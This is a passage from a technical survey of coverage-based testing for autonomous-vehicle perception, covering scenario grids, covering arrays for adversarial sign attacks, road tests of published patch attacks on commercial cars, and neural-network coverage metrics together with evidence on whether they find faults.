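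Two experiments compare this kind of testing with random testing. The earlier one is Hawkins and Alexander's *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019). They built a simple car that had to find a target on a map of roads, junctions and obstacles. They divided each of three distances, such as the one from start to target, into six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. They then generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. The random method had the same computing time and ran every map it produced.

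The guided tests filled about 80% of the cells and the random tests 36%, yet both found all seven planted faults. Each guided map revealed an average of 5.05 faults, compared with 4.50 for each random map. The clearest gain was in two faults that appear only during overtaking. The share of runs that revealed them was 16 percentage points higher on the guided maps, probably because the longer routes gave the car more chances to overtake. When Hawkins and Alexander varied coverage between 38% and 68%, those differences explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

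The seven faults were a poor test of the idea, as Hawkins and Alexander acknowledge, because random testing was almost certain to find them all. They had picked faults that were easy to trigger because the car was so immature that about a third of runs ended in an accident even with no planted fault. They expect coverage to help more with mature software, where the remaining faults appear only in unusual situations, but their data cannot confirm this.

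The later experiment, in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021), used a more realistic simulator and sent a car with a camera through a T-junction, where it had to detect another vehicle and brake. The list of situations had 12 combinations of routes through the junction, plus six levels for each of eight environmental factors, such as fog and rain. The guided generator favoured levels that earlier runs had used least.

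Each method had 100 runs per planted fault, and each produced 30 collisions with no fault planted. Subtracting those 30 gives the number of collisions that each fault added:

| Planted fault | Random tests | Coverage-guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Car ignores detections below 95% confidence | 39 | 28 |
| Car reacts only to vehicles in the centre of the image | 24 | 21 |
| Car reacts only to vehicles that are extremely close | 10 | 7 |

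Tahir and Alexander describe the two methods as similar, although random testing did better on all three faults. They see guided testing's advantage as its even spread, which gives a more trustworthy failure rate for each route through the junction. That helps someone who wants to know where the car is weak, but 100 runs over 12 routes leaves only about eight per route. If four of those eight end in a collision, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 16% to 84%.

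Other tools have found failures in more mature software. *ComOpT* (2021) generated combinations of road and traffic features to test Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software. In these tests, Apollo hit crossing pedestrians and failed to make simple right turns. So tests chosen for coverage do find serious failures, but the two direct comparisons give little reason to think they find more than random tests would in the same time.

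### Who labels the scenarios?

Recent work has made scenario coverage faster to calculate. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, worked with 90,000 scenes from vehicles of the American self-driving company Nuro. They took 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, from a large study of human drivers. A mostly automatic annotator labelled 10,000 scenes. The team used these to train a model that reads images and text to label the other 80,000. A much smaller model, SCOUT, then learned to reproduce those labels. It takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

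On a set of 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT's labels had an average precision of 0.82 and an average recall of 0.79. That may be good enough for estimating how common a conflict is, but coverage is more sensitive to errors. If one scene is enough to cover a type of conflict, a single false label among 90,000 scenes can make a type that never occurred count as covered. De Gelder and colleagues describe the same problem with their own metrics, where false detections of scenarios raise time coverage.

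SCOUT is fast because it works from features that the vehicle's perception software has already computed from its sensors, rather than from the camera images. But if an attacker hides a motorcycle from the perception software, the motorcycle may also be missing from those features, and the coverage tool could then record an empty junction. Testers who stage attacks should therefore label the scenes from an independent record of what was there.

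*WM-Cov* (2026), a tool for testing in simulated worlds, calculates coverage for single dimensions, including the ODD, the interaction between road users and the type of failure, and for selected pairs of dimensions. It then combines the two:

coverage = α × (weighted average of single-dimension coverage) + (1 − α) × (pairwise coverage)

The combined figure is a weighted average of single-dimension and pairwise coverage, with a weight α that the user chooses between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a set of tests with full single-dimension coverage and 50% pairwise coverage gets 75%, the same as a set with 75% of each, although the first set leaves half of the pairs untried. The separate figures are therefore more useful than the combined one. If the type of failure is included as a dimension, a safer car can also get a lower coverage figure, because the entry for a failure it never has stays empty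 however long the tests last.

### Making the attack part of the grid

A tester can extend any of these lists beyond ordinary traffic by adding the attack and its conditions as further dimensions. An item could then be "projected image, 20 metres away, at dusk, in rain" rather than just "stop sign in rain".

*PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark of physical attacks on object detectors, found that weather, distance and viewing angle easily change how well an attack works, and that earlier studies often underestimated this effect. Attacks also did worse on the benchmark than in the papers that introduced them, possibly because the benchmark used newer detectors and stricter conditions. According to *UNDREAM* (2025), which introduces a simulator for designing attacks, existing datasets and simulators often provide light and weather only as fixed presets, if at all.

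Here is an invented grid for the stop-sign camera, with six factors at five levels each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attack medium | sticker, whole-sign poster, projected image, laser, infrared light |
| Distance | 5, 10, 20, 35, 50 m |
| Viewing angle | 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 degrees |
| Lighting | noon, overcast, dusk, street lamps, headlights only |
| Weather | dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow |
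| Speed | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 km/h |

There are 5 to the power of 6, or 15,625, combinations. At ten minutes each, testing them all on a track would take about 325 eight-hour days. Testers of ordinary software often have the same problem and usually use combinatorial testing, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) treats as separate from other kinds of scenario coverage. The tests cover every combination of values for each set of t factors, where t is a small number such as two, rather than every combination of all the factors. This is called t-way coverage, and a compact set of tests that achieves it is called a covering array.

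There are 15 ways to choose two factors and 25 pairs of levels for each choice, which makes 375 pairs to cover. Each test covers 15 pairs, one for each choice of factors. At least 375 ÷ 15 = 25 tests are necessary, and 25 are enough.

To construct them, we number the levels of each factor from 0 to 4 and use every one of the 25 combinations of medium a and distance b. We then set the other four factors to the remainders of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5. For a = 1 and b = 2, the six levels are 1, 2, 3, 0, 2 and 4, which means a poster on the sign, 20 metres away, at 45 degrees, at noon, in heavy rain, at 50 km/h. Any two of the six numbers determine a and b, so no pair can appear in two different tests, and the 25 tests cover all 375 pairs exactly once.

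The same reasoning gives their coverage of larger combinations:

| Factors considered together | Combinations to cover | Covered by the 25 tests | Fewest tests for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 375 | 100% | 25 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 20% | 125 |
| 4 | 9,375 | 4% | 625 |
| 5 | 18,750 | 0.8% | 3,125 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.16% | 15,625 |

A team that runs these 25 tests can truthfully report coverage of 100%, 20% or 0.16%. The figure means little unless the report also gives the value of t.

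### How many factors does a failure need?

The case for small values of t is based on experience with software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real programs in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of failures. This is plausible for ordinary code, because a program often fails when one branch handles a particular pair of values badly, whatever the other values are.

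Suppose the stop-sign camera works like that and fails whenever the attacker uses a projector at dusk. That weakness affects 625 of the 15,625 combinations, and the covering array is certain to include one of them. If every weakness depends on at most two factors and all 25 tests pass, the grid contains no weaknesses. Without that assumption, all the other 15,600 combinations could still fail. So the conclusion that few combinations fail comes almost entirely from the assumption rather than from the tests.

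The 2019 paper acknowledges that a fault may need more than t factors to trigger it, and notes that testers usually combine covering arrays with other methods such as random sampling. An attacker who computes a pattern gives a stronger reason to doubt that testing combinations of t factors is enough. Software faults arise by accident, but an optimised pattern may exploit how one network responds to one sign from a limited range of distances and angles. Changing any of these can ruin the pattern, but the attacker can often choose a place and time that suit it.

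Optimisation can also produce the opposite result, a weakness that hardly depends on the conditions. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras, and tests them in five kinds of weather, at distances of 8 to 12 metres and from eight directions. The patches lowered the detector's confidence in all these conditions, most of all in poor visibility. A handful of tests would expose such a weakness, provided that the tester had the right patch.

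The grid does not help testers find that patch because it has only one level for "sticker", which in the earlier example stands for about 10¹²⁰ patterns. A tester who tries one printed pattern in every weather condition has still covered almost none of the patterns. To make the coverage figure informative, testers need to report how they chose the pattern, how much effort they put into improving it, and whether they computed a new one for each cell.

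### Attacks on commercial cars

The road tests by Wang and colleagues, with their two successes in 30 combinations, show how many factors a real attack can depend on. The team tried three published methods, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, and computed each pattern on two public networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the four cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs. The team drove each combination three times:

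| Method and source network | Success in original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, YOLOv5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
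| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

(The percentages are success rates on networks other than the one used to compute the pattern.)

Each attack succeeded only with a particular combination of method, source network, car and sign type. RP2 worked on car 2's stop-sign recognition only when the pattern came from Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when it came from YOLOv5. Neither worked on that car's speed-limit recognition. The published success rates also did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest published rate but never succeeded, while RP2 had the lowest but was completely reliable against one car.

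These results can be used to check pairwise testing. The method, the source network and the target (a car together with a type of sign) are three factors with three, two and five levels. The smallest set of tests that covers every pair of levels has 15 of the 30 combinations, with one source network for each pairing of method and target. Such a set misses both successful attacks if it tries RP2 from YOLOv5 and SIB from Faster R-CNN on car 2's stop sign, as exactly a third of these 15-test sets do. Testers using one of those sets would report 100% pairwise coverage and no successful attack on a car that two known attacks defeat every time.

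The spatial memorisation described earlier may partly explain why attacks did not carry over from academic networks. To test for it, Wang and colleagues parked each car, placed a sign in view for one to three seconds and then hid it. They waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

But memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. Car 1 did not remember signs, so it should have been easier to attack, yet all six attacks on it failed. Both successful attacks were on car 2, which did remember signs. Differences between the cars' recognition software probably also matter, but these tests cannot separate the two causes.

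### Coverage of a component and coverage of a car

When a car memorises signs, the share of grid cells in which an attack fools the recognition network does not show whether the attack works on the car. Suppose a tester shows the network a stickered stop sign at five distances, and the network misses it at four of them. The attack succeeds in 80% of the cells on the network alone, but it fails on the car because one correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. A pattern that creates a false sign at only one of the five distances has a success rate of 20% on the network, but it succeeds on the car because the car remembers the false sign. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with memorisation, the success rates of hiding and creating a sign can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more.

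Distance is therefore a sensible factor when testing a network but not when testing a car, which passes through every distance as it approaches the sign. If the tester removes distance, the 15,625 cells become 3,125 approaches, each containing five cells that the tester has to judge together. A coverage figure for the network doesn't apply directly to the car, even if both tests use the same stickers, weather and light.

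Until recently, few researchers tested more than the component under attack. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* and found that only about 25% of the work included a test of how the whole vehicle drives. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most studied kind, the share was 7.4%. They then simulated attacks on stop signs under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The detector results and vehicle results often contradicted each other, even in common driving conditions.

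Errors in a component can be harmless to the car, for example when a detector misses a sign that is still too far away to matter. But the component can also look safer than the car. RP2's low success rate on academic networks would have given a tester little reason to try it on a real one. Testing only the component can therefore both raise false alarms and miss real weaknesses.

In a whole-vehicle test, the car may crash for reasons unrelated to the attack. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) dealt with the same problem for accidental sensor faults. They ran Baidu's Apollo through the same simulated scenarios with and without faults such as raindrops on the lens or a displaced camera, and counted a safety violation only if the fault had caused it. The same paired design would suit attacks. Testers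 would run each scenario once with a clean stop sign and once with the sticker, and count a cell as covered only after both runs.

Tian and colleagues also tried to reproduce the simulated violations with a physical vehicle and succeeded with more than 60% of them. That is a good result for a simulator, but a substantial minority of the failures did not reappear. The result also doesn't show whether a real car would be safe in the cells where the simulated car drove safely. A coverage report should separate simulated tests from physical ones, and component tests from whole-vehicle tests.

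### Missing light and weather

A team could save work by filling some cells of its grid from published attacks, if the papers stated their test conditions. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and could not find the weather and lighting for 14 of them, or 29%. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests, and even fewer cover a range of conditions. This is partly because road tests require a closed track, safety drivers and expensive cars, while simulators are not yet good at reproducing effects such as infrared light in fog.

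When a paper omits the test conditions, a tester cannot tell which cell of the grid its result belongs in. Wang and colleagues were unusually careful to report theirs. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons between 1 pm and 4 pm, and checked the brightness with a light meter. Their results can therefore be placed in the grid, but they cover only one level each of lighting, weather and speed. At dusk, the two attacks that always worked might fail, and some of the 28 that never worked might succeed.

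## How is the coverage of a neural network calculated?

Neural coverage describes what happens inside the network that processes the camera images, rather than around the car as scenario coverage does. Testers calculate neural coverage from the network's internal numbers, without needing a list of attacks. In principle, a sticker that no analyst had thought of could raise the figure if it put the network into a state that earlier tests had not reached.

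### From lines of code to neurons

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, which are small units of calculation. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input for the next layer. In the stop-sign camera, the first layer takes in pixel values and the last produces a score for each type of sign. Neurons in early layers typically respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to larger shapes, although some neurons don't match any feature a person could name.

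Ordinary code coverage is almost useless for neural networks, because the program runs the same lines for every image. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks, including three that steer a car from camera images, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code every time. They proposed counting active neurons instead, reasoning that a neuron transforms the output of earlier neurons much as a statement transforms the results of earlier statements. With ten inputs and an activation threshold of 0.75, the share of active neurons ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%.

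The analogy has a weak point. A statement either runs or doesn't, but every neuron produces a number for every image. Pei and colleagues therefore count a neuron as active when its activation exceeds a threshold t, since a neuron with a low output has little influence on the next layer:

neuron coverage(T, t) = (neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one test in T) ÷ (all neurons)

(The formula printed in their paper requires the activation to exceed t for every test, but their explanation makes clear that one test is enough.)

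Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. For one input, four of the six activations are above 0, but only one is above 0.75. Coverage is therefore 4/6 (0.67) at a threshold of 0 and 1/6 (0.17) at a threshold of 0.75.

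To make layers comparable, testers often rescale each layer's activations for each image so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The most active neuron in a layer then always passes the threshold, even if the whole layer barely responds to the image.

The number of neurons also depends on how the tester counts them. Pei and colleagues counted 1,560 in a version of DAVE-2, a steering network from the chip company Nvidia. Harel-Canada and colleagues took DAVE-2 from the same project and counted 82,669. The difference probably comes from convolutional filters. Each filter applies one set of weights at many positions in the image, so a tester can count it as one neuron or as one neuron per position.

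### Why a few images can be enough

*NPC* (Xie, Li et al., 2022) cites experiments in which a few inputs reached 100% neuron coverage. If each neuron were active for 30% of images, independently of the others, ten images would leave only 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8%, of the neurons uncovered.

Neurons in a real network do not activate independently, so coverage grows more slowly than it would if they did. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues found that one image activated about 84 of 268 neurons. Based on their overlap figures, two images of the same digit together activate about 94, and two images of different digits about 121. But at a low threshold, a few varied but ordinary images still cover much of the network, and after that even a very unusual image can add little coverage.

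A higher threshold delays this but can leave many neurons uncovered, and a tester can't tell whether those neurons need a better test or whether no image could activate them. At a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, together covered only 57.7% of the neurons in another of the networks.

Full coverage can leave most combinations of active neurons untested. In the six-neuron network, two images that each activate a different three neurons give 100% coverage but produce only two of the 64 possible on-off patterns. Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for their metric with a network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. The fault occurs only when the neurons for "nose" and "red" are active together, so an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without revealing it.

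### Dividing up a neuron's range

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single threshold with a range for each neuron, from its lowest to its highest activation on the training images. Tests can cover parts of that range or go beyond it.

Suppose a neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 10 in training and the tester divides this range into k = 5 equal sections. Four tests produce activations of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. The first three fall into two of the five sections, so k-multisection coverage for this neuron is 40%. The fourth is above the range, so the tests have passed one of its two ends and boundary coverage is 50%. Strong-activation coverage is based only on the upper end, so it is 100%.

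Two further measures compare neurons within a layer. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. (This k is unrelated to the number of sections.) Top-k patterns are the different combinations of most active neurons across all the layers. Ma and colleagues calculated all five measures for VGG-19, an image classifier with 16,168 neurons, using the same 5,000 photographs:

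| Measure | What the tester counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | sections reached | 1,000 × neurons | 32.2% |
| k-multisection, k = 10,000 | sections reached | 10,000 × neurons | 13.5% |
| Boundary | ends of the range exceeded | 2 × neurons | 2.8% |
| Strong activation | upper ends exceeded | neurons | 4.6% |
| Top-k, k = 1 | neurons that were ever the most active in their layer | neurons | 58.8% |
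| Top-k, k = 3 | neurons that were ever among the three most active | neurons | 81.6% |
| Top-k patterns, k = 1 | different patterns | nothing | 4,999 |

Some of these figures could never have reached 100%. Each image puts a neuron into at most one section, so 5,000 images can cover at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections. Boundary coverage also cannot reach 100% in many networks, because a ReLU neuron that output zero for some training image cannot output anything lower. If this is true of every neuron, the maximum is 50%.

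The pattern count has the opposite defect. Nearly every photograph produced its own pattern, so on this network the count is close to the number of photographs.

### Pairs of neurons and paths through the network

None of the percentages in the table measures whether one neuron affects another. In ordinary software, a strict form of code coverage called MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) checks whether each condition affects a decision. If a program brakes when "the sign is a stop sign" and "the junction is near" are both true, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition alone can change whether the program brakes.

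*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies modified condition/decision coverage, a software testing criterion, to neighbouring layers. It treats the neurons in one layer as conditions and a neuron in the next as the decision. One variant, sign-sign coverage, requires two images for each pair of condition and decision neurons. Between the two images, both neurons must switch on or off, while no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer switches. Other variants accept a large enough change in value instead of a switch.

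*Testing Deep Neural Networks* also proves that neuron coverage is the weaker criterion, but the stronger one takes far more work to meet. Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each contain 200 neurons and have 10,000 pairs between them, and each pair needs two suitable images. DeepCT, a related method, applies t-way coverage, described earlier for driving conditions, to the on-off states of neurons in the same layer. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs with four combinations each, so covering every pair means covering 19,800 items.

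Many of these pairs may be irrelevant to the network's decision. Xie and colleagues therefore propose neuron path coverage, which selects neurons by their contribution to the decision. The method starts from the score of the predicted class and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons in each layer according to their contributions. The neurons with the largest shares form the image's critical decision path.

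To check that these paths matter, Xie and colleagues set neurons to zero. In one image classifier, the path contained on average 13.3% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to zero changed the prediction for every training image, while setting all the others to zero changed 1.5% of predictions.

The next step is to group the training images of each class by the similarity of their paths and merge each group into one typical path. A tester then compares a new image's path with the typical paths for its predicted class, layer by layer:

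similarity = (neurons in both paths) ÷ (neurons in at least one of the paths)

If the new path uses neurons 1 to 4 in some layer and the typical path uses neurons 3 to 6, the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The tester divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, called buckets, and coverage is the share of buckets that the tests have filled. With 10 classes, 4 groups per class, 5 layers per group and 200 buckets per layer, the total is 40,000 buckets. A second version uses the distance between activations along the path instead of the overlap between neurons.

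Many buckets may be impossible to fill. In a layer of ten neurons, the similarity can take only 32 values above zero, so at least 168 of its 200 buckets stay empty whatever the tests are. The tester can avoid this by choosing fewer buckets, but then the coverage percentage rises without any new tests.

Causal coverage also concerns links between neurons. The tester uses statistical tests of independence to work out which neurons influence which others, then compares the resulting graph with a reference graph. This requires test images that separate features which usually occur together. If every red object in the images is a stop sign, the activations of a neuron for "red" and one for "octagon" will rise and fall together, whether or not either influences the other.

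### Distance from familiar images

An attack may produce activations unlike those of any training image, and surprise coverage measures such differences. The tester records a set of activations for each test image and calculates their distance from those of the training images, using one of several formulas. The tester then chooses an upper limit, divides the range below it into buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test image. Xie and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 buckets between 0 and 2 for one version of the metric.

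A stop sign with an adversarial sticker might fill a bucket that ordinary signs leave empty. But the calculation reduces each image to a single distance, so images of two completely different stickers can fall in the same bucket, in which case the second does not increase coverage. A picture of random noise might also fill one of the distant buckets, although no camera on a working car would produce it.

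Input Domain Coverage addresses implausible images by modelling the inputs rather than the network under test. The tester trains a variational autoencoder, a second network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Ideally, each number corresponds to a meaningful property, such as the size or angle of a sign. The tester divides each number's range into intervals and counts how many combinations of intervals the tests cover. For example, eight numbers form 28 pairs, and with ten intervals per number each pair has 100 combinations, which gives 2,800 combinations to cover.

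*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, calls this method Input Distribution Coverage. (Its abbreviation, IDC, also stands for Importance-Driven Coverage, which counts combinations of activation ranges among a few important neurons.) According to the survey, Input Distribution Coverage discards images that differ too much from the training data. That makes sense when testing for accidental faults, but it could also discard an image of a stop sign with a strange printed pattern, which a security tester wants to include.

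### Coverage without a list

All these methods divide continuous values into categories, and someone has to choose where one category ends and the next begins. The designers of NLC, short for Neural Coverage, wanted to avoid such choices. NLC uses covariance, which measures how strongly two neurons' activations vary together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons:

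NLC = (sum of the absolute covariances over all m × m pairs) ÷ m²

The NLC of a network is the sum of the NLCs of its layers. In the earlier single-neuron example, two extra tests lowered the NLC from 100 to 62.5.

Among other objections, Kim and colleagues criticize NLC for having no maximum and for depending on the order of the tests. To measure the effect of order, they shuffled each set of test images 20 times and compared the highest and lowest results. The gap was between 0.84% and 4.22% for three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, it was between 7.46% and 10.42%.

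NLC also doesn't show which neurons vary together, because it adds up the covariances. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one set of tests, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third, while the first and third have a covariance of 0. In another set, the first and third have a covariance of 2, and the other pairs have a covariance of 0. NLC is 16/9, or 1.78, in both cases.

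Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the table of covariances instead, which measures the volume over which the activations spread. The determinant is 56 for the first set and 48 for the second. They concede that using it would leave the more basic problems unsolved. It is also zero whenever the tests don't outnumber the neurons in the layer, so a tester would need thousands of images to get a nonzero value for a large layer.

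Summing NLC over the layers also distorts it. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. That layer produces the class scores, so NLC mostly reflects how widely those scores vary, with little information about the rest of the network. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately.

Thresholds and buckets are arbitrary, but they produce a fixed list. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure could have the same advantages.

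### Using coverage to generate tests

Most of these criteria also serve to generate new tests. DeepXplore begins with an image that several networks classify in the same way, for example as a stop sign. It picks one of the networks at random, along with a neuron that no test has activated yet, and changes the image to increase this value:

(the other networks' scores for "stop sign") − λ₁ × (the chosen network's score for "stop sign") + λ₂ × (the neuron's activation)

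The first two terms favour images on which the chosen network disagrees with the others, and the third favours new coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Because all the terms vary smoothly with the pixels, the program can calculate the direction of change that increases the total fastest, change the image slightly in that direction and repeat. It stops when the networks disagree, and adds the image to the tests. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as making the whole image darker or adding small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens.

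In three experiments on MNIST, setting λ₂ to 1 rather than 0 raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Pei and colleagues still consider the term worthwhile because the resulting images differed more from the originals.

Because DeepXplore compares networks with each other, people don't have to label every new image. But if a sticker fools all the networks in the same way, their outputs match and DeepXplore doesn't record a fault. Attackers who compute a pattern on a public network rely on this kind of similarity between networks.

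Many other tools use fuzzing, a technique from ordinary software testing in which a program makes many small changes to existing inputs. Guo and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which the tool picks an image, alters it (for instance by rotating it or adding fog), runs the network, and checks whether the output changed when it should not have. If the altered image reaches a new item on the coverage list and still resembles the original, the tool keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Some tools also work on images that they have rarely used or that recently led to new coverage.

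In this cycle, a list that is too short soon stops giving guidance, because nothing counts as new once neuron coverage reaches 100%. A list that is too long gives no guidance either, because if nearly every photograph has its own top-k pattern, as with VGG-19, the tool would keep nearly every altered image. Xie and colleagues describe the same problem. Choosing thresholds and buckets largely means finding a useful level between these extremes.

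Coverage-guided generation also differs from an attack in its aim. An attacker needs only one weakness and gains nothing from covering new neurons. The score the attacker wants to change guides the search, although *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) criticises methods that search for adversarial examples without a coverage criterion as completely unguided.

### Which networks have researchers tested?

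The survey by Guo and colleagues covers research from October 2017 to April 2025, and most of it concerns image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. MNIST appears in 64 of the 89 papers, CIFAR-10 in 48 and ImageNet in 25. Only 9 use the driving images released by the online school Udacity. The most common networks are LeNet, VGG and ResNet, which are all convolutional.

The stop-sign camera needs an object detector, a network that finds several objects in one image and marks the position of each. Guo and colleagues group the fuzzing tools into nine areas of application, including image classification, autonomous driving, speech recognition and malware detection, but neither object detection nor LiDAR has its own category. Many of the driving studies concern networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. One method, LV-CIT, comes closer to object detection.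 It pastes several known objects into one image and checks whether the network names them all, but not whether it locates them.

A tester could still calculate neuron coverage or the DeepGauge measures for a detector or a LiDAR network, since both have activations. Path coverage is harder to transfer because it starts from the score of a single predicted class, and a street scene may contain a stop sign, a lorry and three pedestrians. The tester could trace a separate path for each detected object, but if a sticker hides the stop sign from the detector, there is no detection to start from.

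Few coverage criteria are designed for transformers, the type of network behind language models and many newer vision systems. Transformers contain attention weights, which set how much each part of the input influences the processing of every other part. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists only one criterion for transformers, MNCOVER, which divides activations and attention weights into sections and counts the sections reached. MNCOVER was designed for text, where the parts are words. The survey lists no criterion designed for vision transformers, where the parts are usually patches of the image.

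Most of the criteria in the survey also require access to the network's internals: 73.4% require some internal information, such as activations, and 13.9% require full access, including weights. The remaining 12.7% use only inputs and outputs. A carmaker that buys a sealed camera unit from a supplier could calculate only these, unless the supplier agreed to measure the rest.

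## Does higher neural coverage find more faults?

Neural coverage is useful for finding faults only if test sets with higher coverage expose more of them. The first studies, in 2017 and 2018, suggested that they do. Most studies since 2019 have found little or no connection, although they define faults differently. Some count every wrong output, others count groups of similar wrong outputs, and a few instead measure how easily an attacker can fool the network.

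### The first reports

Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore produced more varied images by raising neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues, who reviewed the early work, credit DeepTest (2018) with the first evidence linking coverage to faults. DeepTest shifted, rotated or otherwise altered road images and checked whether a steering network still output a suitable angle. In the same year, Ma and colleagues found that most of their DeepGauge coverage measures rose when they added adversarial examples to ordinary test images.

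The DeepGauge result may come from adding more images to the test set, whether or not they were adversarial. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, checked this with an image classifier and k-multisection coverage, which counts how many sections of each neuron's usual range the tests reach. An initial 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

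Li and colleagues objected to the early claims in 2019. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022), they argued that coverage adds nothing to ordinary methods of computing adversarial examples, which find the errors by themselves. Li and colleagues also tested ordinary images and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of images the network got wrong.

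One criticism of neural coverage is that the items it counts, such as sections of a neuron's output range, are too coarse for adversarial examples and too fine for natural errors. They are too coarse because a clean stop sign and an almost identical altered one can put a neuron into the same section. Testing the clean sign then marks that section as covered, even though the altered sign would have caused an error. They are too fine because natural errors are rare, so a tester can cover thousands of new sections without finding one.

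### Comparing networks

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, measured robustness instead of counting faults. Their main measure was CLEVER, which estimates how much an image has to change before the network's answer can change. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on MNIST digits and 11 on CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks, including the originals. They then ran the standard test images through every network and compared coverage with robustness.

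Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with the CLEVER robustness scores, at between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Networks in which the test images activated more neurons therefore tended to be slightly less robust. No other criterion correlated significantly with robustness on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, strong-activation coverage, which counts neurons driven above their usual range, had a weak positive correlation with robustness, and several other criteria had negative ones.

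This comparison keeps the test images the same and changes the network, whereas someone testing a stop-sign camera has one network and wants to know which images to add. Two networks can also differ in their share of active neurons just because their layers are arranged differently. A correlation of −0.29 across networks is therefore weak evidence of whether a test set with higher coverage would find more faults in a particular network.

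In a second analysis, which is closer to the tester's problem, Dong and colleagues compared the coverage added by the attacked images with the robustness each network gained from retraining. None of the criteria showed a positive correlation. They suggest this may be because a programmer fixes a bug by changing the faulty code, while retraining can change the whole network so much that it is effectively a new one.

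### Pushing attacks towards higher coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests. They used two standard attacks, PGD and CW, which search for a small change to an image that makes the network err. They gave each attack an extra term that rewards even activation within a layer, so that more neurons pass the threshold. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, including two versions of the steering network DAVE-2.

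A fault in this study is a successful attack, so a test set's fault rate is the share of its 100 altered images that the network gets wrong. For the steering networks, Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the range of steering angles into 25 steps of 2 degrees and treated each step as a separate answer.

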